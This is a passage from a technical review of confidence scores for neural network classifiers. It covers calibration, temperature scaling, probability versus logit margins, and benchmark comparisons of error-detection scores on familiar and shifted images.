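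Severe overconfidence still occurs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about pictures. The larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. Part of this gap may come from how the experiment combined word probabilities over very short answers. If 0.999 were the average top probability, the margin would average at least 0.998, because the runner-up can have at most the remaining probability. Any useful ranking of the answers would then depend on tiny differences near 1. The smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was also overconfident, with an ECE of 0.228, but its confidence did vary from answer to answer.

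### Why training distorts the probabilities

Most classifiers are trained to reduce a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. This loss never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce it by making its logits larger. The table shows the effect in a two-class problem, assuming that every image has the same logit margin and that the network correctly classifies all training images and 95% of test images.

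| Logit margin | Stated top probability | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.218 |
| 8.00 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.400 |

The training loss falls from each row to the next. The test loss is lowest at a logit margin of 2.94, where the predicted probability matches the true 95%, and then rises because the few mistakes add very large losses. Accuracy is the same in every row.

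Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found higher calibration errors in deeper and wider networks and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), but they did not claim that depth, width or weight decay caused the errors.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reaches a compatible conclusion through theory. In its idealised network, the loss is lowest when the internal features of each class are as large as the penalty on their size allows, and larger features produce larger logits.

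*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tests the overfitting explanation directly, though not on classifiers. It examines models that estimate the shape of a scene from pictures and attach a confidence to each pixel. After training to the optimum of its training loss, the part that produces the confidence was calibrated on the training pictures but overconfident on new ones.

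Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the miscalibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on a simpler kind of classifier whose calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

Label smoothing has the opposite effect. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, it changes the training targets from 1 for the right class and 0 for the others to 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest at a logit margin of ln 91, or about 4.5, and a larger margin increases the loss. A network that reproduces these targets on new images and is right 99% of the time is underconfident by eight percentage points.

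If an image's true class probabilities are known, the smoothed loss is lowest when each output equals 0.9 times the true probability plus 0.01. The added 0.01 cancels in the subtraction, so the probability margin is 0.9 times the true margin. Smoothing therefore doesn't change how images rank by probability margin or by top probability. It can change how they rank by logit margin, which is the log of the ratio between the top two probabilities. Suppose one image has true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and another has 0.51 for the top class, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. The ratio is 9.0 for the first image and 9.4 for the second, but smoothing changes these to 8.2 and 7.9, so the first image now ranks higher.

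Real training only approximates this optimum, so the algebra does not show how smoothing affects the ranking in practice. It also does not explain ConvNeXt's underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence in newer models, but they did not separate their effects.

### How temperature changes the margin

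The cat photograph from the first example has logits of 4, 3, 1 and −1. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The top probability falls from 0.702 to 0.523, the second rises from 0.258 to 0.317, and the margin falls from 0.444 to 0.206. The prediction is still "cat", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections that multiply and add logits, only temperature scaling never changes the classifier's answers. They also show that raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by the temperature. Someone who receives only probabilities from a commercial system can therefore still apply temperature scaling.

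Fitting the temperature is easy unless the held-out set contains no mistakes. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which gives the top class a probability of 1 on every input and makes overconfidence worse. This is likely when the set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest rejecting any temperature below 1 as a simple guard, but this would also prevent correcting an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt, which needs one that low.

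Changing the temperature never changes the predicted class for an image, but it can change which of two images has the larger margin. Suppose image A has logits of 0, −1.5, −6 and −6 relative to the leading class, and image B has 0, −2, −2 and −2. Image A has one class close behind the leader, while image B has three slightly further behind.

| Temperature | Probability margin, A | Probability margin, B | Top probability, A | Top probability, B |
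|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.300 | 0.636 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 0.814 | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

At a temperature of 1, the logit margin is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Their order is the same at every temperature, so the logit margin ranks B higher in every row. The probability margin ranks A higher at temperatures of 1 and 2 and B higher in the other rows. The top probability ranks A higher at every temperature except 0.25.

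This happens because the top probability is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−dᵢ/T)), where T is the temperature and dᵢ is how far the logit of rival class i falls below the top logit. At T = 1, the terms for B's three rivals add up to more than the term for A's single close rival. Lowering T shrinks every term, but it shrinks those for distant rivals faster. Eventually the term for A's close rival exceeds the sum for B's three, so A has the lower top probability.

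This explains the result from Liang and colleagues in the previous section, that the top probability's ranking approaches the logit margin's as the logits grow. Their lemma also covers entropy and a score based on the squares of the probabilities, but not the probability margin. The same reasoning applies to it, though. With d for the logit margin and T for the temperature, the probability margin approaches 1 − 2e^(−d/T) as T falls, if only one class has the second-highest logit. At a given temperature, this expression depends only on d and rises with it.

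At very high temperatures, all K class probabilities approach 1/K, and the difference between the top two is close to d/(KT). The probability margin therefore again ranks images as the logit margin does, which is why B leads in the first row of the table. The top probability instead ranks them by how far the leading logit is above the average of all the logits. The probability margin and the logit margin disagree mainly at moderate temperatures, where the probabilities are neither nearly equal nor close to 0 or 1.

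Liang and colleagues find this sensitivity troubling, because a researcher could make a softmax score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits. With labelled images, a researcher can find the scale at which the probabilities fit best, such as the multiplier of about 6.7 in the four-cloud problem, so Liang and colleagues go too far in that case when they add that no scale between the extremes is the natural one. Their concern does hold for published comparisons. The more overconfident a network is, the more closely its softmax scores rank images as the logit margin does, so a comparison between the scores can depend on whether someone adjusted the temperature first.

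### What a calibrated margin would be

ECE, as these studies compute it, measures the calibration of only the top probability. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) sets out stricter standards. The strictest, canonical calibration, requires every probability in a list to match how often that class occurs among the inputs that receive that list. Class-wise calibration checks each class's probability separately. Calibration of the top probability alone is the weakest of the three. As *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) illustrates, a test of it uses only the highest probability for each input, so it doesn't check the runner-up's probability.

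Calibrating the second-highest probability as well may still not be enough to make the margin reliable. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) defines calibration for each place in the ranking, so the second choice, for instance, must be right as often as the second-highest probability implies. The network below, a variant of the invented one in the previous section, meets this standard for its first and second choices. It gives one list of probabilities to half of its images and the other list to the rest.

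| Class probabilities | First choice right | Second choice right | Stated margin | Observed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 50% | 39% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 | 70% | 22% | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Across all images, the first choice has a probability of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. The second choice has a probability of 0.39 for half the images and 0.22 for the other half, and is right 39% and 22% of the time respectively. The margin is still wrong by ten points in each half, too high in one and too low in the other. Testing each probability separately does not reveal these errors, because the test of the first choice averages over images with different second-choice probabilities.

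The margin is calibrated if, among all images with margin m, the share on which the first choice is right minus the share on which the second choice is right equals m. Canonical calibration guarantees this, but calibration of the top probability does not.

Testing whether the margin is calibrated requires labelled images that were not used to train the classifier or fit the temperature. Each image scores +1 if the classifier's first choice is right, −1 if its second choice is right, and 0 if neither is. The images are then grouped by margin, and each group's average score is compared with its average margin. The average absolute difference, weighted by group size as in ECE, is the margin's calibration error.

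This test needs more data than the usual one. In a group where the first choice is right 60% of the time and the second 30%, the average of the +1, −1 and 0 values over 100 images has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for the accuracy. Matching the precision of the accuracy estimate would take more than three times as many images.

Even a calibrated margin gives only a range for the chance of error, as in the previous section. A user who wants a single figure can instead measure how often the first choice is right at each level of the margin, then fit a curve that converts the margin into an estimated accuracy. If the curve always rises with the margin, the order of the images stays the same.

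A single temperature may not calibrate the margin. It can make the average top probability match accuracy, but the logits then determine how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) mentions earlier comparisons of temperature scaling with vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately. Temperature scaling did better on the top probability but worse when the measure covered every class.

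Even with three classes, a correction can improve one measure of calibration and worsen another. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) describes a correction that cut the calibration error of the hardest class by 37% and improved calibration for two of the three classes, but raised the ECE of the top probability by 33%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the per-class error groups images by the probability of a given class, while the ECE groups them by the highest probability. A low published ECE is therefore weak evidence about the margin.

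### Scores that shift together

Scores can also go wrong when a system gives all the candidates higher scores on one input than on another, for reasons unrelated to which candidate is right. *One Score, Two Decisions*, the rare-disease study, shows how much the margin can help in that situation. Exomiser, a program that ranks genes using a patient's symptoms, put the right gene first for 13.3% of 939 patients with extremely rare diseases. Among the tenth of patients with the widest margins, it was right for 29.0%. The top score could not pick out a useful tenth, because so many patients tied for the highest value.

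The study also added artificial shifts to the scores of a second ranking program. The top score's AUROC fell by as much as 0.292, while the margin's did not change, as follows from the algebra. This does not by itself show that the margin predicts errors, because the centred top score is equally unaffected by shifts and performed poorly.

Removing the shift directly gives better evidence. Subtracting an estimate of it from the second program's top score raised accuracy among the most confident tenth from 45.8% to 80.3%, close to the margin's 81.0%. The shift was therefore probably the main reason the top score had done badly. The correction worked this well only with a fitted temperature and an estimate based on the leading candidates' own scores.

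For an ordinary image classifier, however, softmax already removes such shifts. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by the same amount, so the top probability stays the same, as do both margins. The rare-disease results are therefore evidence for using the margin instead of a raw top score, but not for using it instead of the top probability.

Another test in the same study, which involved linking medical terms to dictionary entries, fits this reading. With a scoring method that already put different inputs on a common scale, the study found no clear difference between the margin and the top score. With a scoring method that lacked a common scale, the margin's AUROC was 0.793 and the top score's was 0.743.

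### Better calibration, same ranking

A correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change which predictions trigger a warning at a given coverage, however much it improves ECE. For example, in the audit of 3D reconstruction models, all seven models were overconfident, but their confidence still ranked the errors within a picture usefully. A correction with two fitted constants removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking.

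Temperature scaling is a less clear case because it can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested how much this matters on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes, using the top probability as the score. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three but hardly changed excess AURC. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most.

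In the same paper, a small extra network also learned to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, those features contained information about mistakes that was missing from the top probability, with or without temperature scaling. No rescaling of the outputs could recover it.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its measurements. In its example, the top probabilities of two three-class images are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1 but 0.411 and 0.428 at 3, so their order swaps. The paper argues that such swaps are rare because two images tie only at isolated temperatures. But a swap happens whenever the tie falls between the old temperature and the new one, as it does for the margins of A and B between 1 and 0.5. How often this happens depends on the network. The experiments also scored the top probability, so they do not show that temperature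 has equally little effect on the margin's ranking.

In *Knowing When to Answer*, Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer questions about videos. They call ordinary calibration "weak" and use "strong" for calibration that is accurate on each input, which Chow's rule needs. They argue that temperature scaling can't improve the ranking because it preserves the order of inputs by confidence, but this is true for two classes and not in general.

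Calibration is still useful because it makes the error rate predictable. Suppose a two-class network is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2. A user who wants every accepted answer to have at most a 5% chance of error sets a margin threshold of 0.90, which would be correct if the probabilities were calibrated. An answer at that threshold has a raw logit margin of 2.94. Dividing by the temperature gives a corrected logit margin of 1.47, so the real chance of error is about 19%. Without calibration, the user would need a threshold of 0.994 to keep the chance of error to 5%. Calibration makes the 0.90 threshold give the intended 5% limit, but with two classes it doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the score is no better at finding mistakes.

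Someone with enough labelled images could find the 0.994 threshold by trial, without calibrating anything. Calibration is harder to avoid when a threshold is calculated from how much harm errors and warnings do, or when several classifiers have to share one threshold. Neither model in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* had a single confidence threshold that worked across its tasks.

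A fitted temperature can also become wrong when the images change. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA by 0.034 on heavily corrupted ImageNet images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found mixed results for networks that interpret satellite images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of DOFA-Base by 0.017 under the mildest shift reported but raised it by 0.058 under the most severe. It reduced the ECE of OLMo-Base at every level of shift. A threshold that corresponded to a 5% chance of error on the calibration images may therefore correspond to a quite different chance later, even if the margin still ranks the images usefully.

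## Benchmark comparisons on familiar images

Researchers cannot determine mathematically whether errors in a particular network's probabilities help or hurt the margin, so they compare confidence scores on labelled test images. A fair comparison uses the same classifier for every score. Because the classification mistakes are then identical, any difference in AURC or AUROC comes only from how each score ranks the predictions.

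### Eighty-four ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva ran a large test of this kind in 2023 and revised it in 2024. For each of 84 networks pretrained on ImageNet, they computed six scores from the logits. They used 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images for tuning and the other 45,000 for testing, and repeated this over ten random splits. Their main measure is normalized AURC, which is rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one.

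The table shows their results for two networks. They chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because it had the lowest AUROC in an earlier survey of ImageNet classifiers when the top probability was used as the score. VGG16 is less accurate, but its top probability already ranks its answers well.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Probability margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
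| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Highest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, switching from the top probability to the probability margin cuts normalized AURC by 13%, and switching to the logit margin cuts it by 56%. On VGG16, the same switches raise it by 3% and 12%. These differences are much larger than the variation between random splits, although the 3% increase would be hard to see on a plotted curve. The probability margin falls between the other two scores on both networks, so its gain and its loss are both smaller than the logit margin's.

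Because the top probability ranks EfficientNet-V2-XL's answers poorly, no threshold on it brought the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. At low coverage, a stricter threshold raised the error rate, because some of the network's most confident answers were wrong. With a better score computed from the same logits, the system could accept 55.3% of the images at an error rate of 2%.

Cattelan and Silva also averaged the gains over all 84 networks, since one cannot judge what is typical from two hand-picked networks. For each network, they subtracted a score's normalized AURC from that of the top probability and counted the difference as zero unless it exceeded 0.01. For the two networks above, the logit margin's gains are 0.246 and −0.021. Their ordinary average is 0.113, but Cattelan and Silva's method gives 0.123 because it counts the loss on VGG16 as zero.

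| Score | Average gain over 84 networks, improvements only |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 |
| Probability margin | 0.020 |
| Top probability, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.037 |
| Probability margin, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.041 |
| Logit margin | 0.055 |
| Probability margin, temperature fitted for AURC | 0.056 |
| Top probability, temperature fitted for AURC | 0.058 |
| Highest logit after rescaling each image's logits | 0.069 |

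Cattelan and Silva justify this average by noting that a user with labelled images can test a new score and return to the top probability if the new score does worse. The figures therefore measure the benefit of having each score as an option, not the effect of switching all 84 networks to the margin without checking. Entropy's average of zero means that it did not beat the top probability by more than 0.01 on any network.

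In the full comparison, some scores improved on the top probability for 58 of the 84 networks, but none gave a worthwhile gain for the other 26.

### Why underconfidence favours the margins

Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high top probabilities tended to rank their answers well, while networks with flatter probabilities could improve most by using another score. These results went against their initial suspicion that overconfidence caused the poor rankings.

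They describe one kind of underconfidence that would explain this, in which a network gives too much probability to classes that are very unlikely to be right. The table shows three invented images from a problem with 1,000 classes. The last column gives the top probability after removing all but the top two classes and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1.

| Image | Top | Runner-up | All other classes | Probability margin | Logit margin | Top, other classes removed |
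|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 3.22 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

If the probability of the other classes is only a by-product of training, the correct order is 1, 2, 3, as in the last column. The logit margin gives this order because it ignores those classes. The top probability puts image 1 last. The probability margin moves image 1 above image 3 but leaves it just below image 2, correcting one of the top probability's two mistakes. This matches its intermediate result on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

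If the probability assigned to the other classes is accurate, image 1 has a 50% chance of error and should rank last, as it does under the top probability. This is the rank reversal described in the section on mathematical arguments. The feature of the margin that causes ranking errors when the probabilities are accurate can therefore improve the ranking when they are not.

The cause of the underconfidence is less certain. Cattelan and Silva suspect label smoothing and mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, but they did not test either directly. Results from Shin and Kim's study also suggest that training matters. Two networks with the same architecture, size and pretraining data but different final training classified 85.1% and 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, yet the more accurate one had the lower AUROC for its top probability, 0.865 against 0.878. This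 comparison does not show whether underconfidence caused the difference.

Changing the temperature can have much the same effect as switching scores. Cattelan and Silva usually got their best results by focusing a score on the largest logits, which a low temperature does. When they chose the temperature that minimized AURC on the tuning images, EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalized AURC fell to 0.196 for both the top probability and the probability margin. The logit margin, which temperature cannot affect, had 0.194, so the large differences between the three scores almost disappeared.

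A temperature fitted for calibration helped much less, leaving the top probability at 0.351 and the probability margin at 0.314. The best temperature for calibration is therefore not always the best for ranking errors. A user who has labelled images and only needs a ranking is better off tuning the temperature for ranking.

The best method overall was slightly better than the logit margin. It subtracts the mean from an image's logits, divides them by their p-norm, and uses the highest result as the score. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the centred logits' absolute values, each raised to the power p. When p is large, the many small logits have little effect on the norm.

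On EfficientNet-V2-XL, this method reached 0.169, compared with 0.194 for the logit margin. Part of its advantage may come from choosing p separately for each network, whereas the logit margin has no parameter to tune. Tuning p required fewer than 500 labelled images for a nearly optimal result on ImageNet. On VGG16, however, tuning produced no meaningful improvement over the ordinary top probability.

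### Near-ties in 2026

Kuboyama compared the probability margin, top probability and entropy on ten classifiers, five architectures each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The comparisons used AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all images. Each score came first at least once in the first four comparisons, which is good evidence that none is always best. The paper gives the individual winners and their leads only in its data files, so it is poor evidence of how much the choice matters.

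Kuboyama mainly studied how many labels it takes to identify the best score. For each classifier, the procedure revealed the labels of the 10,000 test images one at a time until the remaining labels could no longer change which score was best. This took between 68% and 91% of the labels.

The task was easier when any score within 0.0005 AUGRC of the best was acceptable, and the procedure then needed 50% to 67% of the labels. A difference of 0.0005 means five more accepted errors per 10,000 images, averaged over all levels of coverage, and few users would label thousands of images to avoid that.

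These label counts are higher than an ordinary statistical comparison would require, because Kuboyama required certainty about which score did better on the whole test set. Even so, they are a reason for caution about Cattelan and Silva's advice to test a score and return to the top probability if it does worse. A few hundred or a few thousand images should be enough to detect a gain as large as the one on EfficientNet-V2-XL, but it is much harder to tell which of two nearly tied scores is better, and the choice has less effect on the warnings. Kuboyama's comparison also carries some risk of overfitting, since the networks' developers had used the same test images to monitor training.

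Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a warning signal that takes more computation. Their system makes six slightly altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it two degrees, blurring it or adding a little noise. It then measures how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the top probability changes. It combines the two measurements into a consistency score, on the assumption that a prediction that changes easily is more likely to be wrong.

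The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on unaltered images. This study uses the logit margin, so the figures are not direct evidence for the probability margin.

| Networks | Top probability | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained on the new images | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, only the last layer trained on the new images | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
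| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

Entropy scored 0.870 on the first group and 0.878 on the second, so it also beat the consistency score on both. The scores for the top probability and the logit margin never differed by more than 0.005. Every run used only 1,000 test images, and the groups share some networks and image collections, so the logit margin's three narrow wins do not establish that it is better.

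Kalita and Singh also explain why the extra copies added so little. An alteration changes the answer only if it moves the logits enough for another class to have the highest one. Suppose the logit margin is 3. Lowering the top logit by 1.5 and raising the runner-up by 1.5 closes the gap. The size of that change is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12, and no smaller change can close it. In general, a change can flip the answer only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the size of the change. Answers with small margins are therefore the most likely to flip, and the margin already identifies them.

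Consistency added little information beyond the margin when Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins. How far an answer moved distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing. The full consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as one ordinary classification.

Altered copies were more useful for improving the probabilities themselves. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging the class probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies raised the AUROC of the top probability from 0.920 to 0.939. That gain is far larger than any difference between the top probability and the margin in this study.

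### Wrong answers with a wide margin

In Kalita and Singh's study, about 600 images per run had a top probability of at least 0.90, and about 15 of these were misclassified. The probability margin for each of the 600 must have been at least 0.80, because the second class could have a probability of at most 0.10. Among these images, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.773, meaning that it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in about 77% of pairs. This was lower than its AUROC across all images, and catching most of the 15 errors would have meant flagging many correct answers too.

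A confident wrong answer can have exactly the same class probabilities as a right one. No margin threshold can separate the two, so detecting such errors requires other information.

Shin and Kim look for that information in the network's last internal layer. For a network with 768 features in that layer, their method, Canary, removes the 512 directions along which the training images vary most. Shin and Kim assume the classifier already uses most of the information in those directions. In the remaining 256, Canary measures the distance from the new image to the 100th-nearest training image among those the network correctly assigned to the class it predicts for the new image. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class, even if the margin is wide. Canary combines this distance with the top probability, using a weight fitted on ordinary validation images.

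The choice of what to remove matters because many measurements that seem useful repeat information already in the top probability. Measuring an image's distance only to training images in its predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone. When Shin and Kim combined the distance with the top probability, which the classifier already computes, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points.

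Most of Canary's published tests use shifted images, where its gains were largest for networks whose top probability ranked errors poorly. Canary can miss an error when a photograph of one kind of animal looks in every measured respect like a typical example of another, because the photograph's distance from the wrong class will be small. Shin and Kim did not compare Canary with the margin.

*A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure that still uses the class probabilities but also considers which classes they belong to. The margin is the same for 90% cat and 10% dog as for 90% cat and 10% truck. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, however, 56 of 244 errors are confusions between cats and dogs, and only 4 are between cats and trucks.

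Their method, REL-U, learns a weight for every pair of classes from answers labelled right or wrong. A pair gets a high weight if both classes tend to receive appreciable probability when the network is wrong, and a low weight if this also happens often when it is right. To score a new image, REL-U multiplies the two probabilities in each pair by the pair's weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weight for cat and dog is 1 and the weight for cat and truck is 0.1. Counting each pair in both orders, the first image above scores 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.18 and the second scores 0.018. A higher score means more doubt, so REL-U would flag the cat–dog image first.

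Dadalto and colleagues measured the share of errors accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions. For a DenseNet with 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this share was 32.7% with the top probability and 18.3% with REL-U. On 10,000 such images, either method would flag about 470 correct predictions, but using the top probability would leave about 196 of the 600 errors undetected, compared with about 110 for REL-U.

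Some of this gain came from tuning. REL-U used a fitted temperature and a small adjustment to the input image, while the top probability used neither. Doctor, a score based on the sum of squared probabilities, had the same kinds of tuning and missed 21.5% of errors, much closer to REL-U's rate. On CIFAR-100, REL-U and Doctor both missed 41.5%. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with mixup, REL-U missed 37.6% of errors, compared with 24.5% for Doctor.

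AUROC was similar across the methods, so REL-U's advantage at one threshold does not mean it ranks errors better overall. The REL-U experiments also did not test the margin. REL-U can give different scores to two images with equal margins if their runner-up classes differ, but not to two images with identical probabilities for every class.

### Ranking unlabelled inputs for software tests

Software testers use the same scores to choose which images to label. They may have a million unlabelled images from a working system and enough money to label a few thousand. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) describes the usual task as ordering the inputs so that those that expose faults come first. For a classifier, this means putting likely mistakes first, so a tester who uses the margin starts with the images where it is smallest.

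A common measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. It equals 1 − p/n + 1/(2n), where p is the average position of the misclassified inputs and n is the number of inputs. In the ten-image example from the first section, sorting from the smallest margin upwards puts the mistakes J, I and C in positions 1, 2 and 8. Their average position is 3.67, which gives an APFD of 1 − 0.367 + 0.05 = 0.683.

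For a fixed classifier and set of inputs, APFD adds no information about the ranking beyond AUROC, because APFD = 1 − e/2 − (1 − e)(1 − AUROC), where e is the error rate. With an error rate of 0.30 and the margin's AUROC of 0.762, this gives 0.683 again. A score with a higher AUROC must therefore also have a higher APFD, so software-testing results can serve as further evidence of how well a score warns of errors.

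The early work focused on scores other than the margin. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) used entropy as its example of a score computed from softmax probabilities. According to the paper, such scores add very little computation but apply only to networks with a softmax output. A later method, DeepGini, ranks inputs by one minus the sum of their squared class probabilities.

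Weiss (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the DeepGini experiments with 32,200 trained models and eight test datasets. DeepGini outperformed more elaborate methods that examine a network's internal activity, as its inventors had reported, but the top probability and entropy performed as well as DeepGini. These findings fit the near-ties on CIFAR, though they support the margin only indirectly because it is not one of the two scores Weiss singles out.

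### Rare classes and unequal costs

A benchmark with tens of thousands of images can still be too small to show how well a confidence score detects a particular kind of mistake. Cattelan and Silva's test sets had about 45 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If a network misclassifies a fifth of one class, there are only nine errors on which to evaluate the margin for that class. Anything that happens once in 10,000 images would appear four or five times in the whole set. A score can therefore perform very well on average while missing most errors on one unusual object.

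Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the data used to train a network's last layer on CIFAR-10, then tested the network on equal numbers of images from all ten classes. It classified only 9% of the bird and cat images correctly, but its answers for them stayed the same under an average of 82% of small image alterations. The experiment measured stability rather than the margin, but stable answers tend to have wider margins, so many of these mistakes could also pass a margin threshold.

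An ordinary benchmark, with the same class frequencies in its test and training images, would probably have hidden the problem. Birds and cats together would make up only 0.5% of the test images, so getting 91% of those wrong would add less than half a percentage point to the overall error rate and hardly change AURC. The failure was obvious only because birds and cats made up a much larger share of the test set than of the training data, which is already a departure from familiar conditions.

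AURC, AUROC and APFD also give no extra weight to dangerous errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, five of which could injure someone. At the same number of false alarms, one score flags 80 errors but only one of the dangerous five, while another flags 70, including all five. The second score is the better choice for a car, even though it flags fewer errors overall.

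## Tests on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

So far the test images have mostly resembled the training images. In use, the classifier of cats, dogs, foxes and trucks from the first section may receive a photo of a cat taken at night, a photo of a horse, or a cat picture that someone has altered to make the network output "dog".

A good confidence score would respond differently to each input. The cat at night belongs to a listed class, so the score should be low only if the network misclassifies it. The horse belongs to no listed class, so every answer is wrong and the score should always be low. Someone chose the altered picture to cause a mistake, and may also have chosen it to keep the score high.

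### Distance from a boundary and distance from the data

A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features. The logits of two classes are equal along a flat boundary in feature space, and the difference between them grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary. The logit margin therefore reflects an image's distance from the nearest boundary rather than its distance from the training images.

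Suppose a single feature separates cats from dogs. Training cats have values near 3, training dogs have values near −3, and the logit margin is twice the feature's absolute value. A typical cat has a margin of 6. A cat in poor light might have a value of 0.5 and a margin of 1, which is a useful warning. A strange image with a value of 12 gets a margin of 24, four times that of a typical cat, although no training image had a value near 12.

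Many foreign images still get low confidence. Pearce and colleagues explain that a deep network learns to respond to features that distinguish its training classes. A foreign image usually has few of those features, or has them in combinations that match no class well. Their simplified model describes an image by the strength of its features and by how well those features match the leading class, where 1 is a perfect match. It treats all the other classes as tied. The table shows the model's results for ten classes.

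| Feature strength | Match with leading class | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 10.1 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.402 |

Weak features or a poor match alone leaves the probability margin above 0.8. It falls sharply only when both occur together.

Pearce and colleagues trained a network on one of five image collections and tested it on the other four. On average, the top probability separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.884 for entropy and 0.926 for a score based on how common an image's internal features were in training. They attribute the 0.042 improvement over entropy mainly to unfamiliar images that lie far from the training data but in regions where the network is confident. They attribute the remaining 0.074 shortfall from a perfect score of 1 to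 unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of training images. No score computed from the logits can detect an unfamiliar image whose features match those of a training image.

The problem nearly disappeared with a network pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to tasks such as recognising flowers and pets. Its top probability detected foreign images with an average AUROC of 0.990. These tests did not include the margin, and their foreign images came from unrelated collections. For a network trained on cats and dogs, a horse is probably harder to detect as foreign than a handwritten digit.

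High accuracy does not guarantee that a network can detect unfamiliar images either. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks to recognise three digits, some with the last layer's weights fixed in various arrangements, and then showed them pictures of clothing. All the networks classified more than 99% of digits correctly. The AUROC for detecting clothing was 0.986 when the network learned its last layer's weights, but between 0.695 and 0.736 with three poor fixed arrangements.

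### Why confidence can grow without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that very high confidence far from the training data is a general property of ReLU networks, a common type of network. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

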